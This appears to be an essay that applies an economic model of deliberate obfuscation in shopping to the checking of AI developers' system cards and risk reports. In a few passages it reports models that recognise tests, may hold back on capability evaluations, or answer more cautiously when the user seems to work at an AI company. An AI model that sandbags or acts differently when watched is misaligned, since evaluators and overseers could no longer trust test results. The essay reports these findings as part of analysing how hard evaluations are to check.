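# Opaque AI System Cards and the Signal-Jamming Model of Search Costs

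## System cards, the people who check them, and what checking costs

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model, describing the model's capabilities, safety test results and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their major releases. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which are not tied to any one release, to present its argument for how large the risks from its models are.

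Much of what outsiders know about a new model's safety comes from system cards, which they often find hard to check. The subject itself may make checking hard, but the difficulty may also benefit the developer. Economists have a model of shopping in which a seller profits by making its prices slow to discover, and an AI developer could similarly benefit by making its claims slow to check.

### From model cards to system cards

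The system card descends from the much shorter model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release a card of one to two pages with each machine-learning model. The group, most of them at Google, presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They suggested nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance (such as the age or skin type of the people in a photograph), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Their two sample cards covered a program that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

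The proposal responded to concern that faults in commercial systems had come to light only after people were using them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. If a card broke results down by group, a buyer could see such a fault beforehand. The proposal still left room for secrecy. Companies might disclose less than academics would, and nobody had to reveal proprietary training techniques.

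A model is usually only one part of a product, and in February 2022 Meta introduced system cards to describe how several models work together. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, quotes Meta's reasoning that a card for an image classifier alone gives an incomplete picture, because the same classifier might flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. Meta wrote its cards for ordinary users. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, counted 22 of them, including some on how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for a different kind of document, which reports far more safety testing. Microsoft and Google publish rough equivalents under other names, and there is no common format.

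OpenAI published a current example, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17 with the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It has sections on training data, the company's internal use of the models, safeguards, and dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Some cards also include work by outside groups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an evaluation group.

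The 2018 model card was meant to help someone choose a model, such as a smile detector. A system card in 2026 has to support claims about what a model cannot do, for example that it would be of little use to someone designing a weapon. Such claims are much harder to check than an accuracy score.

Risk reports are newer. Anthropic wrote a pilot report in 2025, based mainly on evidence from its model Claude Opus 4, and made the reports a regular requirement in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company publishes a report every three to six months, regardless of what it releases in between. Each report covers every model that Anthropic has deployed publicly and some that it uses only internally. A system card is largely a collection of results, whereas Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August presents its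 case on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) as a chain of numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and an overall risk rating comes near the end. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by an AI policy research organisation, welcomes the gain in transparency but adds that the reports still rest largely on self-reporting.

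The two kinds of document depend on each other. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report", so a reader who wants the argument has to read that report.

### Who reads them, and what they decide

Business customers decide whether to adopt a model and how far to trust it unsupervised. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat describe how parts of a card can inform these decisions. A buyer learns from the section on intended use which uses the developer rules out. Poor results on a topic that matters to the business are a reason to have a person oversee the model's work on it, and the list of known limitations helps the buyer decide which guardrails to add. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 model cards, found that the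 cards had a moderate effect on downloads, so documentation does seem to influence such choices a little.

A third-party auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's claims, with or without private access. Auditors decide whether to back a claim in public, dispute it, or report that they could not tell. Their access varies widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, worked only from the internal version of the August report when writing their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact it, and made no redactions. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, got access to OpenAI's models themselves before release. Nobody has settled how much access is enough, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors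 keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

Regulators decide whether to investigate and what to ask for. Mozilla told NTIA that model cards can give regulators a starting point for an investigation. This is a modest role, since an investigator with legal powers can demand more. Journalists decide whether there is a story. Constantin (2026) took the fact in the headline of *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* from the August risk report. Readers like these need to find the relevant sentence but don't have to rerun anything.

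### Checking one claim

Suppose a reader wants to check the claim that a model gives no meaningful help with some dangerous task. In an example from the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra would produce sensitive information about existing and new biological threats. They concluded overall that the model "shows weakness" at thinking up such threats.

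**Finding the test.** Turner (2026), who set aside a weekend to read the card, reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that the biology material runs from page 7 to page 22. OpenAI sorts the tests into those it used to assess "High" capability, those it used for the more serious "Critical" level, and "additional informational assessments". The experts' exercise comes at the end. A reader has to work out which results the company's rating depends on, because a striking score on an exploratory test may not affect it. Someone who knows the field can do this in a matter of hours.

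A test result means little unless the reader knows which version of the model was tested and with what settings. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test of whether a model will help someone evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1 percent of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused all of them, also with the filters off. SecureBio's knowledge scores exclude questions that the model refused, so they measure what the model knows when it answers rather than how much help an ordinary user would get.

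OpenAI discloses that the two experts used a version of the model without safeguards for their exercise and kept their prompts short and open-ended. The details stayed within the testing group because publishing them could point people towards dangerous ideas. An outsider therefore cannot find out what the experts asked by reading further.

A reader of the card has to **judge the elicitation**, which is the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability in a test. When a model does badly, either it lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out, and the reader can't tell which from the score alone. The short prompts were meant to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge at an early stage, so the verdict is decent evidence about beginners but much weaker evidence about a skilled team working for months. The model may also hold back. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this worry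 about the biology results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a long commentary on the card, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Judging all this takes expertise and usually a conversation with the people who ran the test. OpenAI gave SecureBio suggestions on how to get the most out of the model, but a member of the public doesn't get that help.

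**Finding the threshold.** The reader now needs to know what result would have counted as "meaningful help", and sometimes nobody has decided. For example, the GPT-6.2 card describes a simulation in which the model had to carry out several weeks of laboratory work on its own, and OpenAI writes that it does not yet have a threshold for what would be concerning.

In other cases the threshold is defined in another document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the company's judgement that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon, but falls short of "CB-2", the threshold for novel weapons. Under the full wording in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model crosses that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes add that "well-resourced"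 might mean millions of dollars and that the "small number" is in the hundreds. No test score translates directly into this standard. The reader also has to find the right version of the policy, since Anthropic issued five between February and July 2026, and the August risk report has a section on changes to this threshold.

**Rerunning the test** is the most demanding step, and often impossible. One of OpenAI's biology tests, Bio-Probe, asks the model to predict the outcomes of experiments, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Unpublished results are a sensible choice because the model cannot have seen them in training, but outsiders cannot repeat the test without them. The realistic alternative is to run a different test of the same ability, and SecureBio's timeline gives an idea of how long that can take. Its staff received access on October 26, sent preliminary findings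 on October 30, received updated versions of the model on November 6, and delivered the final report on November 13, four days before the release. Testing one area of risk took 18 days, even though these specialists had already run several of the same tests on earlier models and had access to a variant without safeguards that OpenAI has never released.

Reading a system card is quick compared with the weeks it takes to judge elicitation and run tests. For both of these tasks, the reader depends on the developer for answers or access.

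### Search cost and the stopping rule

In economics, a *search cost* is the time and money needed to learn one more relevant fact, such as the price in the next shop or whether a claim in a system card is true. A searcher who weighs costs against benefits follows a *stopping rule* and continues only while the expected gain from one more search exceeds its expected cost.

Suppose a reviewer's time costs $150 an hour. One more check has a 1 in 10 chance of exposing a flaw, and exposing it would be worth $20,000 to her, so the expected gain is $2,000.

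- If she expects the check to take 10 hours, it costs $1,500, and she does it.
- If she expects it to take 20 hours, it costs $3,000, and she stops.

The flaw is equally likely on both lines, and only the time she expects the check to take differs. Her expectation matters because she has to decide whether to check before she starts. Her best guide may well be how long the previous check took.

Real readers do ration their effort in this way. Mowshowitz, who reviews most of the major cards, writes that he tries to skip the parts of the GPT-6.2 card that look the way anyone would expect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he is grateful for how much Anthropic revealed in August, and also notes that he now has another 186-page document to read every so often. Some documents also assume that readers know earlier ones. The section list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, shows that the November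 card for Anthropic's next models gives its update on alignment risk as a change from an earlier analysis. That saves time for people who remember the earlier analysis, but everyone else has to read a second document.

### What counts as obfuscation

*Obfuscation*, in the economic sense, is a choice that makes true information slower or harder to extract. If a developer prints a score in one place and the settings behind it in a separate file under a different name for the test, the disclosure is truthful and complete, but the reader still spends an afternoon connecting the two. Sheer volume can also slow readers down. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has exactly the same effect as giving access to nothing.

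Omission is different because readers can't find what a card leaves out, however long they search. In the card for its language model LLaMA, Meta listed the sources of the training data with percentages, but for LLaMA 2 it mentioned only a "new mix" of publicly available data. When a card makes a false statement, readers easily find an answer, but it is wrong.

Obfuscation is hardest to distinguish from technical difficulty. Krywko describes work by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, which found that models adapt their behaviour to the person they appear to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field does not really know how to solve this. The adaptation makes every test harder to interpret, but no developer chose it. Economists would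 count it in the *intrinsic cost* of search, the part that would remain if nobody made inspection harder than necessary.

An outside reader sees only the total. NTIA complained in 2024 that differences between companies' documents make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns." If a developer writes at length about a model's architecture but briefly about its training data, that might reflect an executive's decision or a fact about the system. OpenAI also has a good safety reason for withholding the details of the pandemic experts' exercise, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason.

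The economists Glenn Ellison and Alexander Wolitzky build their model of shopping around that uncertainty about the intrinsic cost. In the model, a customer who finds one shop slow concludes that shopping is slow everywhere, so she buys where she is. Does an AI developer gain in the same way by making the steps of a check slow, and would the model predict that it does? One difference is that a reviewer can give up on checking a claim without accepting it, whereas the shopper still buys when she stops searching.

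## The signal-jamming model of search costs, step by step

Shops as a group gain when shopping is slow, because customers who can't easily compare prices pay more. It is less obvious why one shop would make its own prices slow to learn. Ellison and Wolitzky (2012), in *A search cost model of obfuscation*, point out that shops able to agree on being slow might as well agree on high prices, so they look for reasons that apply to a shop acting alone and find two. A customer who doesn't know how long shopping should take will judge by the first shop she visits, and a customer who has already spent a long time shopping may be too tired to go on. They model each reason separately, and both models extend an older one by the economist Dale Stahl.

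### Stahl's model of search

Stahl's model avoids a paradox that Peter Diamond published in 1971. Suppose that many shops sell the same good at the same price, and that buyers face a search cost, however small, to visit another shop. Whitmeyer (2021) explains in *Persuasion Produces the (Diamond) Paradox* that any shop can then raise its price slightly without losing the customers already inside. Every shop has this incentive until they all charge the monopoly price, which is what a single seller would charge, and buyers then have no reason to shop around.

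Stahl (1989), in *Oligopolistic Pricing with Sequential Consumer Search*, supposed instead that some buyers learn every price for free, while the rest learn one price for free and pay a search cost for each additional one. The buyers who learn every price give firms a reason to compete. They might be experts who pick up prices through other work, or people who enjoy shopping.

In this example, two firms sell the same good, which costs them nothing to make. Each of 100 buyers wants one unit and values it at 100. Fifty are free searchers, who buy from whichever firm is cheaper. The other fifty are paying searchers, for whom each minute of shopping costs 1, and 25 start at each firm. We assume for now that the highest price either firm charges is 60.

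The firms can't settle on one price. If both charged 60, either could drop to 59 and win all 50 free searchers. If they kept undercutting each other towards zero, either would do better to go back up to 60 and sell only to the 25 paying searchers who walked in. Each firm therefore picks its price at random from a range, with probabilities that make every price in the range equally profitable. At 60, a firm sells only to its own 25 paying searchers and earns 1,500. At 20, it is certain to be the cheaper firm, so it sells to 75 people and again earns 1,500. For a price p in between, let F(p) be the probability that the other firm charges p or less. Then

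p × [25 + 50 × (1 − F(p))] = 1,500, which gives F(p) = 1.5 − 30/p.

If each buyer wants a single unit, the same reasoning with N firms, a share μ of free searchers and a top price P gives F(p) = 1 − [((1 − μ)/(Nμ)) × (P/p − 1)]^(1/(N − 1)).

The average price in the example is about 33. A paying searcher who has found a price of 60 would therefore save about 27 on average by visiting the other firm, and she will go unless the visit costs her at least that much. (At a price of 40, the other firm may well charge more, and a second search is worth only about 9.) The top price is therefore 60 when a visit costs about 27. If visits cost more, firms could charge more, so firms as a group would gain. In Stahl's model, however, the cost of a visit is fixed, so no firm can raise it.

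### A delay that buyers can't see

Ellison and Wolitzky let each firm lengthen the visit. In their signal-jamming model, learning one firm's price takes τ + θ + t minutes:

- τ (tau) is the average time a visit takes without any obfuscation. Everyone knows it, and in the example it is 10.
- θ (theta) is a correction that neither buyers nor firms know in advance. It is the same at every firm. It averages 0 and can't be lower than −5, but it has no upper limit.
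- t is the firm's obfuscation, the minutes it adds on purpose. Adding them costs the firm nothing.

The intrinsic cost of a visit is τ + θ, which is at least 5 minutes and could be far more. The buyer sees only the price and the total time, not the three parts that make up that time. Ellison and Wolitzky give the example of someone who has never hired a home-improvement contractor. If the first contractor spends a long time discussing the job and preparing a bid, she will probably expect the next one to take just as long, because she can't tell how much of that time the job required.

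She can still make an informed guess. In equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, she knows how much obfuscation goes with each price. She subtracts that amount and τ from the total, and puts the remainder down to θ:

inferred θ = total time − τ − expected t.

Her forecast for the next visit is τ, plus the inferred θ, plus the average t across firms. Under the stopping rule, she buys if this forecast exceeds the value of another search, which is about 27 when she has found a price of 60. The minutes she has already spent affect her decision only as evidence about θ.

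The model also has an entry condition, because she has to decide whether to go shopping at all. Before her first visit she expects θ to be 0, so she expects the visit to cost τ plus the average t. She also expects to buy something worth 100 at an average price of 33, a gain of 67. If the expected cost is above 67, she stays at home. Stahl didn't need this condition, because in his model shoppers learn the first price for free.

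### How much delay firms add

Suppose buyers expect 12 minutes of obfuscation at every firm, and θ is 0. An ordinary visit then takes 22 minutes. A buyer who finds a price of 60 after such a visit infers that θ is 0 and expects the next visit to take 22 minutes too. She leaves, because another search is worth 27. The firm loses the sale because the other firm is almost certain to be cheaper.

Suppose the firm secretly adds 6 minutes, so the visit takes 28. The buyer still subtracts 10 and 12, and infers that θ is 6. She expects 28 minutes at the next firm, so she buys at 60. This is a mistake, because the next firm would have taken only 22 minutes. The firm has jammed the signal she was using to learn about θ.

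If buyers come to expect 18 minutes of obfuscation, they correctly infer from a 28-minute visit that θ is 0. They still buy, because 28 is more than 27. If θ is −5, however, a visit takes only 23 minutes. Buyers then realise that shopping is quick and leave, so a firm charging 60 would gain by adding a little more obfuscation. This incentive disappears only when the visit is long enough to keep buyers from leaving even at the lowest possible θ. That requires 10 − 5 + t = 27, so t is about 22.

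The table follows a buyer who has found a price of 60, so that another search is worth about 27 to her.

| Expected t | Actual t | True θ | Length of visit | Inferred θ | Forecast for next visit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 | Searches again |
| 12 | 18 | 0 | 28 | 6 | 28 | Buys |
| 18 | 18 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | Buys |
| 18 | 18 | −5 | 23 | −5 | 23 | Searches again |
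| 22 | 22 | −5 | 27 | −5 | 27 | Buys, but only just |
| 22 | 22 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 | Buys |

Firms in the model choose once, and buyers have correct expectations about those choices from the start. The back-and-forth above only shows why 12 and 18 can't be the answer. At 22, the entry condition also holds comfortably, since the first visit costs 32 on average and is worth 67.

Ellison and Wolitzky prove more generally that paying searchers search at most once. If a paying searcher were about to leave, the shop could keep her by making the visit longer. Because θ has no upper limit, even a very long visit could be due to θ, and a long enough visit will always deter her from going elsewhere. The extra delay costs the shop nothing, so no shop would let her leave. All paying searchers therefore buy at the first shop they visit, whatever it charges. If θ did have an upper limit, some of them might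 search again.

Average obfuscation can't be much above 22 either while the top price is 60. If it were 25, buyers would forecast a 30-minute visit even at the lowest θ. A firm could then charge 62 and keep its customers, so 60 would no longer be the top price.

With these numbers, the top price can be anything from about 11 to 95, depending on the equilibrium, and the model doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs. A firm can't just raise its price from 60 to 61, because buyers don't expect to see 61 and have no set way to interpret it. Ellison and Wolitzky allow a buyer who sees 61 to suspect that θ is at its minimum and that the firm has been wasting her time, in which case she leaves.

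### Why firms obfuscate when nobody is fooled

When buyers expect 22 minutes of obfuscation and get 22, they infer θ correctly. The firms' effort slows everyone down without giving anyone a false belief. Both sides could save time if obfuscation were lower and buyers knew it, but firms can't commit to that because t is hidden. Buyers don't expect only 12 minutes because they know that if they did, a firm charging 60 would add a few more and make a sale it would otherwise lose.

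At 22 minutes, adding another minute of delay would not win a firm any more customers. A firm that dropped its 22 minutes wouldn't lose any either, because its customers would still expect at least 27 minutes at the other shop. Ellison and Wolitzky note that even transparent firms benefit when the rest of the market obfuscates. In the example, a firm has no reason to drop the delay, but only because the delay costs it nothing.

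In this respect the model is unlike earlier models of signal-jamming. The best known is Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of managers' careers. Employers judge a manager's ability by her results, which also depend on effort they can't see, so she works harder to look more able. Employers expect this and allow for it, so they judge her correctly, but if she worked less than they expect, she would look less able than she is. (Heinsalu's 2018 *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* fixed some errors in the mathematics, which left the results qualitatively the same.) In Fudenberg and Tirole's *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (1986), an established firm faces a new rival that uses its current profit to predict its future profit. The established firm therefore has a reason to drive the rival's current profit down and make the market look worse than it is.

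Effort is costly for Holmström's manager, so she stops where a little more would cost her as much as it brings in. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, obfuscation costs nothing, so it has to reach the point where a little more brings in nothing. Firms therefore prepare for even the lowest θ, however unlikely. Ellison and Wolitzky suggest in their 2009 working paper, *A Search Cost Model of Obfuscation*, that the model would look more like the standard ones if obfuscation had a rising cost. Firms would stop earlier, and those charging high prices would lose their customers when θ turned out low. They did not solve that version.

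The three models also differ in what people try to learn. Holmström's employers want to learn about the manager who is jamming the signal, Fudenberg and Tirole's newcomer about its own prospects, and Ellison and Wolitzky's buyer about shopping in general. Because θ is the same everywhere, the buyer doesn't think worse of a firm after a slow visit. In unravelling, by contrast, buyers read a seller's silence as bad news about that seller.

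### The cost of excess obfuscation

If everyone knew that θ was 0, about 17 minutes of obfuscation would be enough to stop a buyer at a price of 60, since 10 + 17 = 27. The remaining 5 minutes are needed only in case θ is −5. Ellison and Wolitzky call this "excess obfuscation", and it occurs at every value of θ except the lowest.

In the example, the extra time is pure waste. A paying searcher spends 32 minutes on her visit instead of 27, which reduces her average surplus from 40 to 35. The firms charge the same prices and sell the same amount as they would with 17 minutes.

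Excess obfuscation also limits how high prices can go. If the top price is P, the cost of the first visit must equal the value of a second search at that price, plus 5 for the excess. The benefit of the first visit is the value of that same second search, plus 100 − P. Buyers shop only if the benefit at least equals the cost, so 100 − P must be at least 5, and P can't be above 95. If θ could be as low as −8, the limit would be 92. With no uncertainty about θ, firms could charge up to 100.

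More uncertainty therefore leads to lower prices. Although this resembles stronger competition, firms drop the highest prices only because shopping has become so slow that buyers would otherwise stay at home. A paying searcher's average surplus is zero with a top price of 95, just as it would be with a top price of 100, no uncertainty and just enough obfuscation to stop her. The extra time has therefore used up everything she saved on the price. Ellison and Wolitzky conclude that excess obfuscation hurts both firms and consumers, where "consumers" means the paying searchers. Free searchers lose no time and gain from the lower prices.

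### Tired buyers and the double deviation

In the paper's other model, buyers know exactly how long a visit would take without obfuscation. Their search costs are convex in time, meaning that each minute of shopping is more unpleasant than the one before. An hour at the first shop therefore makes an hour at the second more unpleasant, whereas in the signal-jamming model a slow first visit only changes what the buyer expects. Ellison and Wolitzky think convex costs are realistic because people who have given up a lot of leisure value what is left more highly. Even very slight convexity can determine prices.

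Suppose again that the top price is 60, and that a buyer who finds it is indifferent between buying and searching again. A firm could now charge 60.10 and also keep her a little longer. The longer visit makes the next one more unpleasant, by enough to outweigh the extra 0.10, so she buys. The firm doesn't lose any free searchers, because it never had any at the top price. Ellison and Wolitzky call this simultaneous change in price and obfuscation a double deviation. It is profitable at any top price below the monopoly price, so the top price has to be the monopoly price. In the example, prices would run from 33 to 100. The double deviation doesn't work in the signal-jamming model because buyers don't expect a price of 60.10 and may draw an unfavorable conclusion from it.

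In the tired-buyer model, a technology that speeds up shopping by lowering τ doesn't reduce prices as long as buyers enter the market, because firms can add enough delay to offset it. The signal-jamming example behaves similarly at a given top price. If τ fell from 10 to 7, obfuscation would rise from 22 to 25 and consumers who incur search costs would be no better off, although a lower τ also makes some equilibria with lower prices possible. Ellison and Wolitzky doubt that the offset is complete in practice. Ellison and Ellison (2009) found plenty of obfuscation among online computer-memory retailers, but search still worked fairly well for at least some customers.

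In the tired-buyer model, more free searchers lower prices but increase obfuscation. When prices are generally lower, a buyer who has found the top price has more to gain from a second search, so firms must delay her longer to stop her from searching again. Once there are enough firms, adding more reduces obfuscation, because prices in Stahl's model then rise with the number of firms.

Ellison and Wolitzky also consider a version of the model in which obfuscation is costly for firms. The cheapest firms then don't obfuscate, because the intrinsic search cost is enough to keep a buyer who has found a bargain, and the most expensive firms obfuscate the most. Between these extremes, obfuscation doesn't always rise with price. In a numerical example with four firms, where 30 percent of consumers search for free, some mid-priced firms don't obfuscate and let their customers look elsewhere, while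 some cheaper firms obfuscate a little. A regulator therefore can't rely on prices alone to rank firms by how much they obfuscate.

### Conditions for obfuscation to pay

**Intrinsic cost.** Firms need to obfuscate only if buyers would otherwise search again. If τ were 32 in the example, even the quickest possible visit would take 27 minutes, and a top price of 60 would hold without obfuscation. Where inspection is naturally slow, a slow inspection is therefore not evidence that firms have obfuscated. Firms have the strongest motive to obfuscate where inspection would otherwise be easy.

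**Competition.** A monopolist has no reason to obfuscate in either model, because the buyer has no other shop to visit. But *Consumer obfuscation by a multiproduct firm* (Petrikaitė, 2018) finds that a firm with several products can gain by making some of them harder to inspect. Customers then look at the products in the order the firm prefers, and those who like the first one stop early, so the firm can charge more for it. *Strategic obfuscation or disclosure by a monopoly* (Cazaubiel, 2016) finds that a monopolist prefers obscuring its future products to announcing them when it also controls customers' cost of coming back later. In both papers the firm is steering customers among its own products, which is a different motive from the one in Ellison and Wolitzky's models.

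The model treats obfuscation as free for the firm. This is often realistic, because a firm can obfuscate simply by not doing something helpful, such as putting all its fees in one prominent list. Other kinds of obfuscation clearly cost money. Mattress shops get manufacturers to give the same mattress a different name in each shop, and complicated bank charges lead to more calls from confused customers. The exact figure of 22 minutes depends on delay being free, but a firm would still be tempted to add a few minutes that buyers don't expect as long as the cost is small compared with the sale.

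Buyers in these models can't leave before they learn the price, which is a serious limitation. Taken literally, it implies that firms should adopt every cost-saving measure that also slows customers down. As Ellison and Wolitzky observe, Bank of America doesn't cut its customer service to one person, because callers would hang up long before they got through. In an earlier version of the paper, they considered buyers who can leave early and found that many of the conclusions still hold if, in equilibrium, buyers finish every visit they begin. This condition excludes markets where people regularly give up halfway.

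*Search and Competition with Flexible Investigations* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021) lets buyers inspect a seller's product one feature at a time and leave whenever they like, for example after finding a serious flaw. Buyers incur one cost to reach each new seller and another for each feature they inspect. Raising the cost of reaching a seller increases prices and profits, as in most search models, while raising the cost of inspection lowers prices and leaves profits unchanged. In this model, sellers' power over buyers therefore comes entirely from the cost of reaching another seller.

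This result helps explain why firms profit from obfuscation in Ellison and Wolitzky's models. Each firm makes its own prices harder to learn, and it gains because a slow visit makes a visit to the next firm seem longer or more tiring. The firm would gain nothing if buyers thought the delay was specific to that firm and weren't tired by it.

**Hidden prices and hidden delays.** If buyers could see the prices of identical products in advance, they would go straight to the cheapest firm, and obfuscating the price would be pointless. The delay has to be hidden too. Ellison and Wolitzky discuss a 2010 model by C. M. Wilson in which buyers can see how slow each shop is before they choose one. A shop can still gain from being slow in that model, because its slowness puts off buyers with search costs. Its quicker rival then concentrates on those buyers and raises its price, which can benefit both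 shops. The obfuscating firm tends to charge less than its rival in Wilson's model, whereas obfuscation generally goes with high prices in Ellison and Wolitzky's models.

### Later work on search and disclosure

In later models, buyers stop at the first firm even when search costs are known and nobody wastes their time, simply because firms control how much a visit reveals. Whitmeyer studies products that suit some buyers better than others, and lets each firm choose how much visitors learn about their match with its product. In one of his examples, the match is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a fully informed buyer stops searching only if it is at least 0.75. A firm that fully informs its visitors therefore sells to a quarter of them. If it instead tells visitors with matches above 0.5 only that they are above 0.5, their average match is 0.75, just enough to make them stop.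 The firm then sells to half its visitors and doubles its profit. All firms have this incentive, and in equilibrium each buyer visits at most one firm and gets no surplus.

Posting prices in advance doesn't get buyers to shop around again. Whitmeyer finds that prices fall to cost, but buyers still visit only one firm and learn nothing useful about how well its product suits them. *Attraction Via Prices and Information* (2024) reaches the same result for posted prices and hidden information. Buyers choose which firm to visit by what they expect to learn there, so a firm that secretly reveals less loses no visitors. According to Whitmeyer, related work shows that active search can return if firms advertise how much information they will provide, even when prices stay hidden.

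The outcome is less bleak when buyers have different search costs. In *Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search* (2025), competition gives firms a reason to reveal more, since a buyer who has looked at everything may come back to them. However many firms there are, it is still an equilibrium for them to reveal poor matches accurately and group all the good ones under one message, which is just strong enough to make every type of buyer stop searching. *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (2025) points out that because all buyers stop at the same message, an observer could wrongly conclude that they all have the same search cost.

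Other papers find that higher search costs can lower prices, contrary to the usual assumption. *Greater search cost reduces prices* (Heinsalu, 2020) models two firms that sell different products. Each firm starts with some customers who already know its price. A customer who searches for the other firm's price must value that firm's product highly, so that firm can charge her a bit more. When search costs rise, fewer customers switch, so the firms have less reason to raise their prices and both charge less. This result requires the firms to be fairly similar. *Shopping and Pricing on Online Marketplaces* (Choi, Dai and Kim, 2016) likewise finds that when firms advertise their prices, lower search costs raise those prices.

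This reversal can also occur without differentiated products. *A Note on Costly Sequential Search and Oligopoly Pricing* changes Stahl's model only by making the first price costly to learn, as Ellison and Wolitzky do. It describes an equilibrium in which some consumers with search costs don't search, and the expected price rises as search costs fall. Ellison and Wolitzky mostly set aside equilibria of this kind.

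Rules about when a firm must reveal its price can also matter. In *Nested search* (2026), buyers inspect a product in two stages, and the firm decides what to reveal about the price at each stage. If a regulation forbids the firm from raising the price at the second stage, its first-stage price becomes a binding commitment. Firms then have to compete at the first stage, before buyers learn how much they like the product and become reluctant to leave.

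## Applying the model to audits of AI developers

A customer who compares several developers before choosing an AI model resembles the shopper in Ellison and Wolitzky's model, and so does an auditor who checks claim after claim at a single developer. The customer can go to a rival, as the shopper can, but the auditor has no rival to visit, so a developer must have a different reason for slowing her down.

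| In the shopping model | Customer comparing developers | Auditor at one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Developer | One claim |
| Price | How good the product is for its price, including its safety | Whether the claim is true |
| Visit | Reading and checking one developer's evidence | Checking one claim |
| Intrinsic cost (τ + θ) | How hard such evidence is to check at any developer | How hard this developer's claims are to check without padding |
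| Obfuscation (t) | Time that one developer adds | Time that the developer adds to some or all checks |
| Stopping | Buying from the developer at hand | Leaving the remaining claims unchecked |
| Who can lengthen the next visit | A rival | The same developer |

### A customer comparing developers

Customers rarely have to search for the price of an AI model, because developers publish it. The shopping model still applies if something else about the product takes time to learn. In Ellison and Wolitzky's example, a shop displays the price of each mattress, but a customer has to ask about the features to know whether the price is good. With an AI model, a customer might spend the time finding out how reliable and safe it is.

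*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collects 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards average 30,700 words, which would take about two hours just to read at 240 words a minute.

A card that is slow to read deters a customer from reading the next one only if she expects the two to be similar. One reason to expect some similarity is that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, which makes every developer's results harder to interpret. But the cards vary a great deal. Campsie and colleagues found that some report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful, and that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model to come with extensive documentation. A customer who has struggled through one developer's card therefore learns only a little about the next. She also learns less from each additional card, because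 someone who has read four already has a fair idea of how long a fifth will take. Signal-jamming should therefore work best on first-time buyers.

The model also requires the developer's effort to be hidden from customers, but they can see how long a card is. If one card has 50 pages and another 250, they can start with the shorter one, which is closer to Wilson's model of visible delays. It is much harder for them to predict how long comparing two cards will take. According to Campsie and colleagues, developers that report the same benchmark may still use different subsets of tasks, or allow the model different tools or amounts of reasoning. A customer discovers this only when she tries to compare the scores. A developer could hide padding in these differences, but they may also be innocent. Developers often introduce their own tests because the old ones no longer capture what matters.

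Customers mostly have to do their own reading. Those who rely instead on a commentator such as Mowshowitz closely resemble the free searchers in Stahl's model. But Ellison and Wolitzky assume that obfuscation doesn't affect free searchers at all, whereas a commentator has to get through the padding before anyone else can benefit.

The comparison with shopping is probably weakest on the last assumption, that the firm gains when search stops. A shopper has to learn the price before she can pay it, but a customer can buy access to an AI model without opening its system card. She can also try two models on her own work in an afternoon, or give up on a difficult card halfway and look at a competitor's. A card that is slow to read keeps her from comparing only if she cares about its contents, finishes it, and then decides not to read another. Customers with strict safety requirements, such as hospitals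 or banks, might do this. With most other customers, the developer probably gains little from a slow card.

### An auditor at one developer

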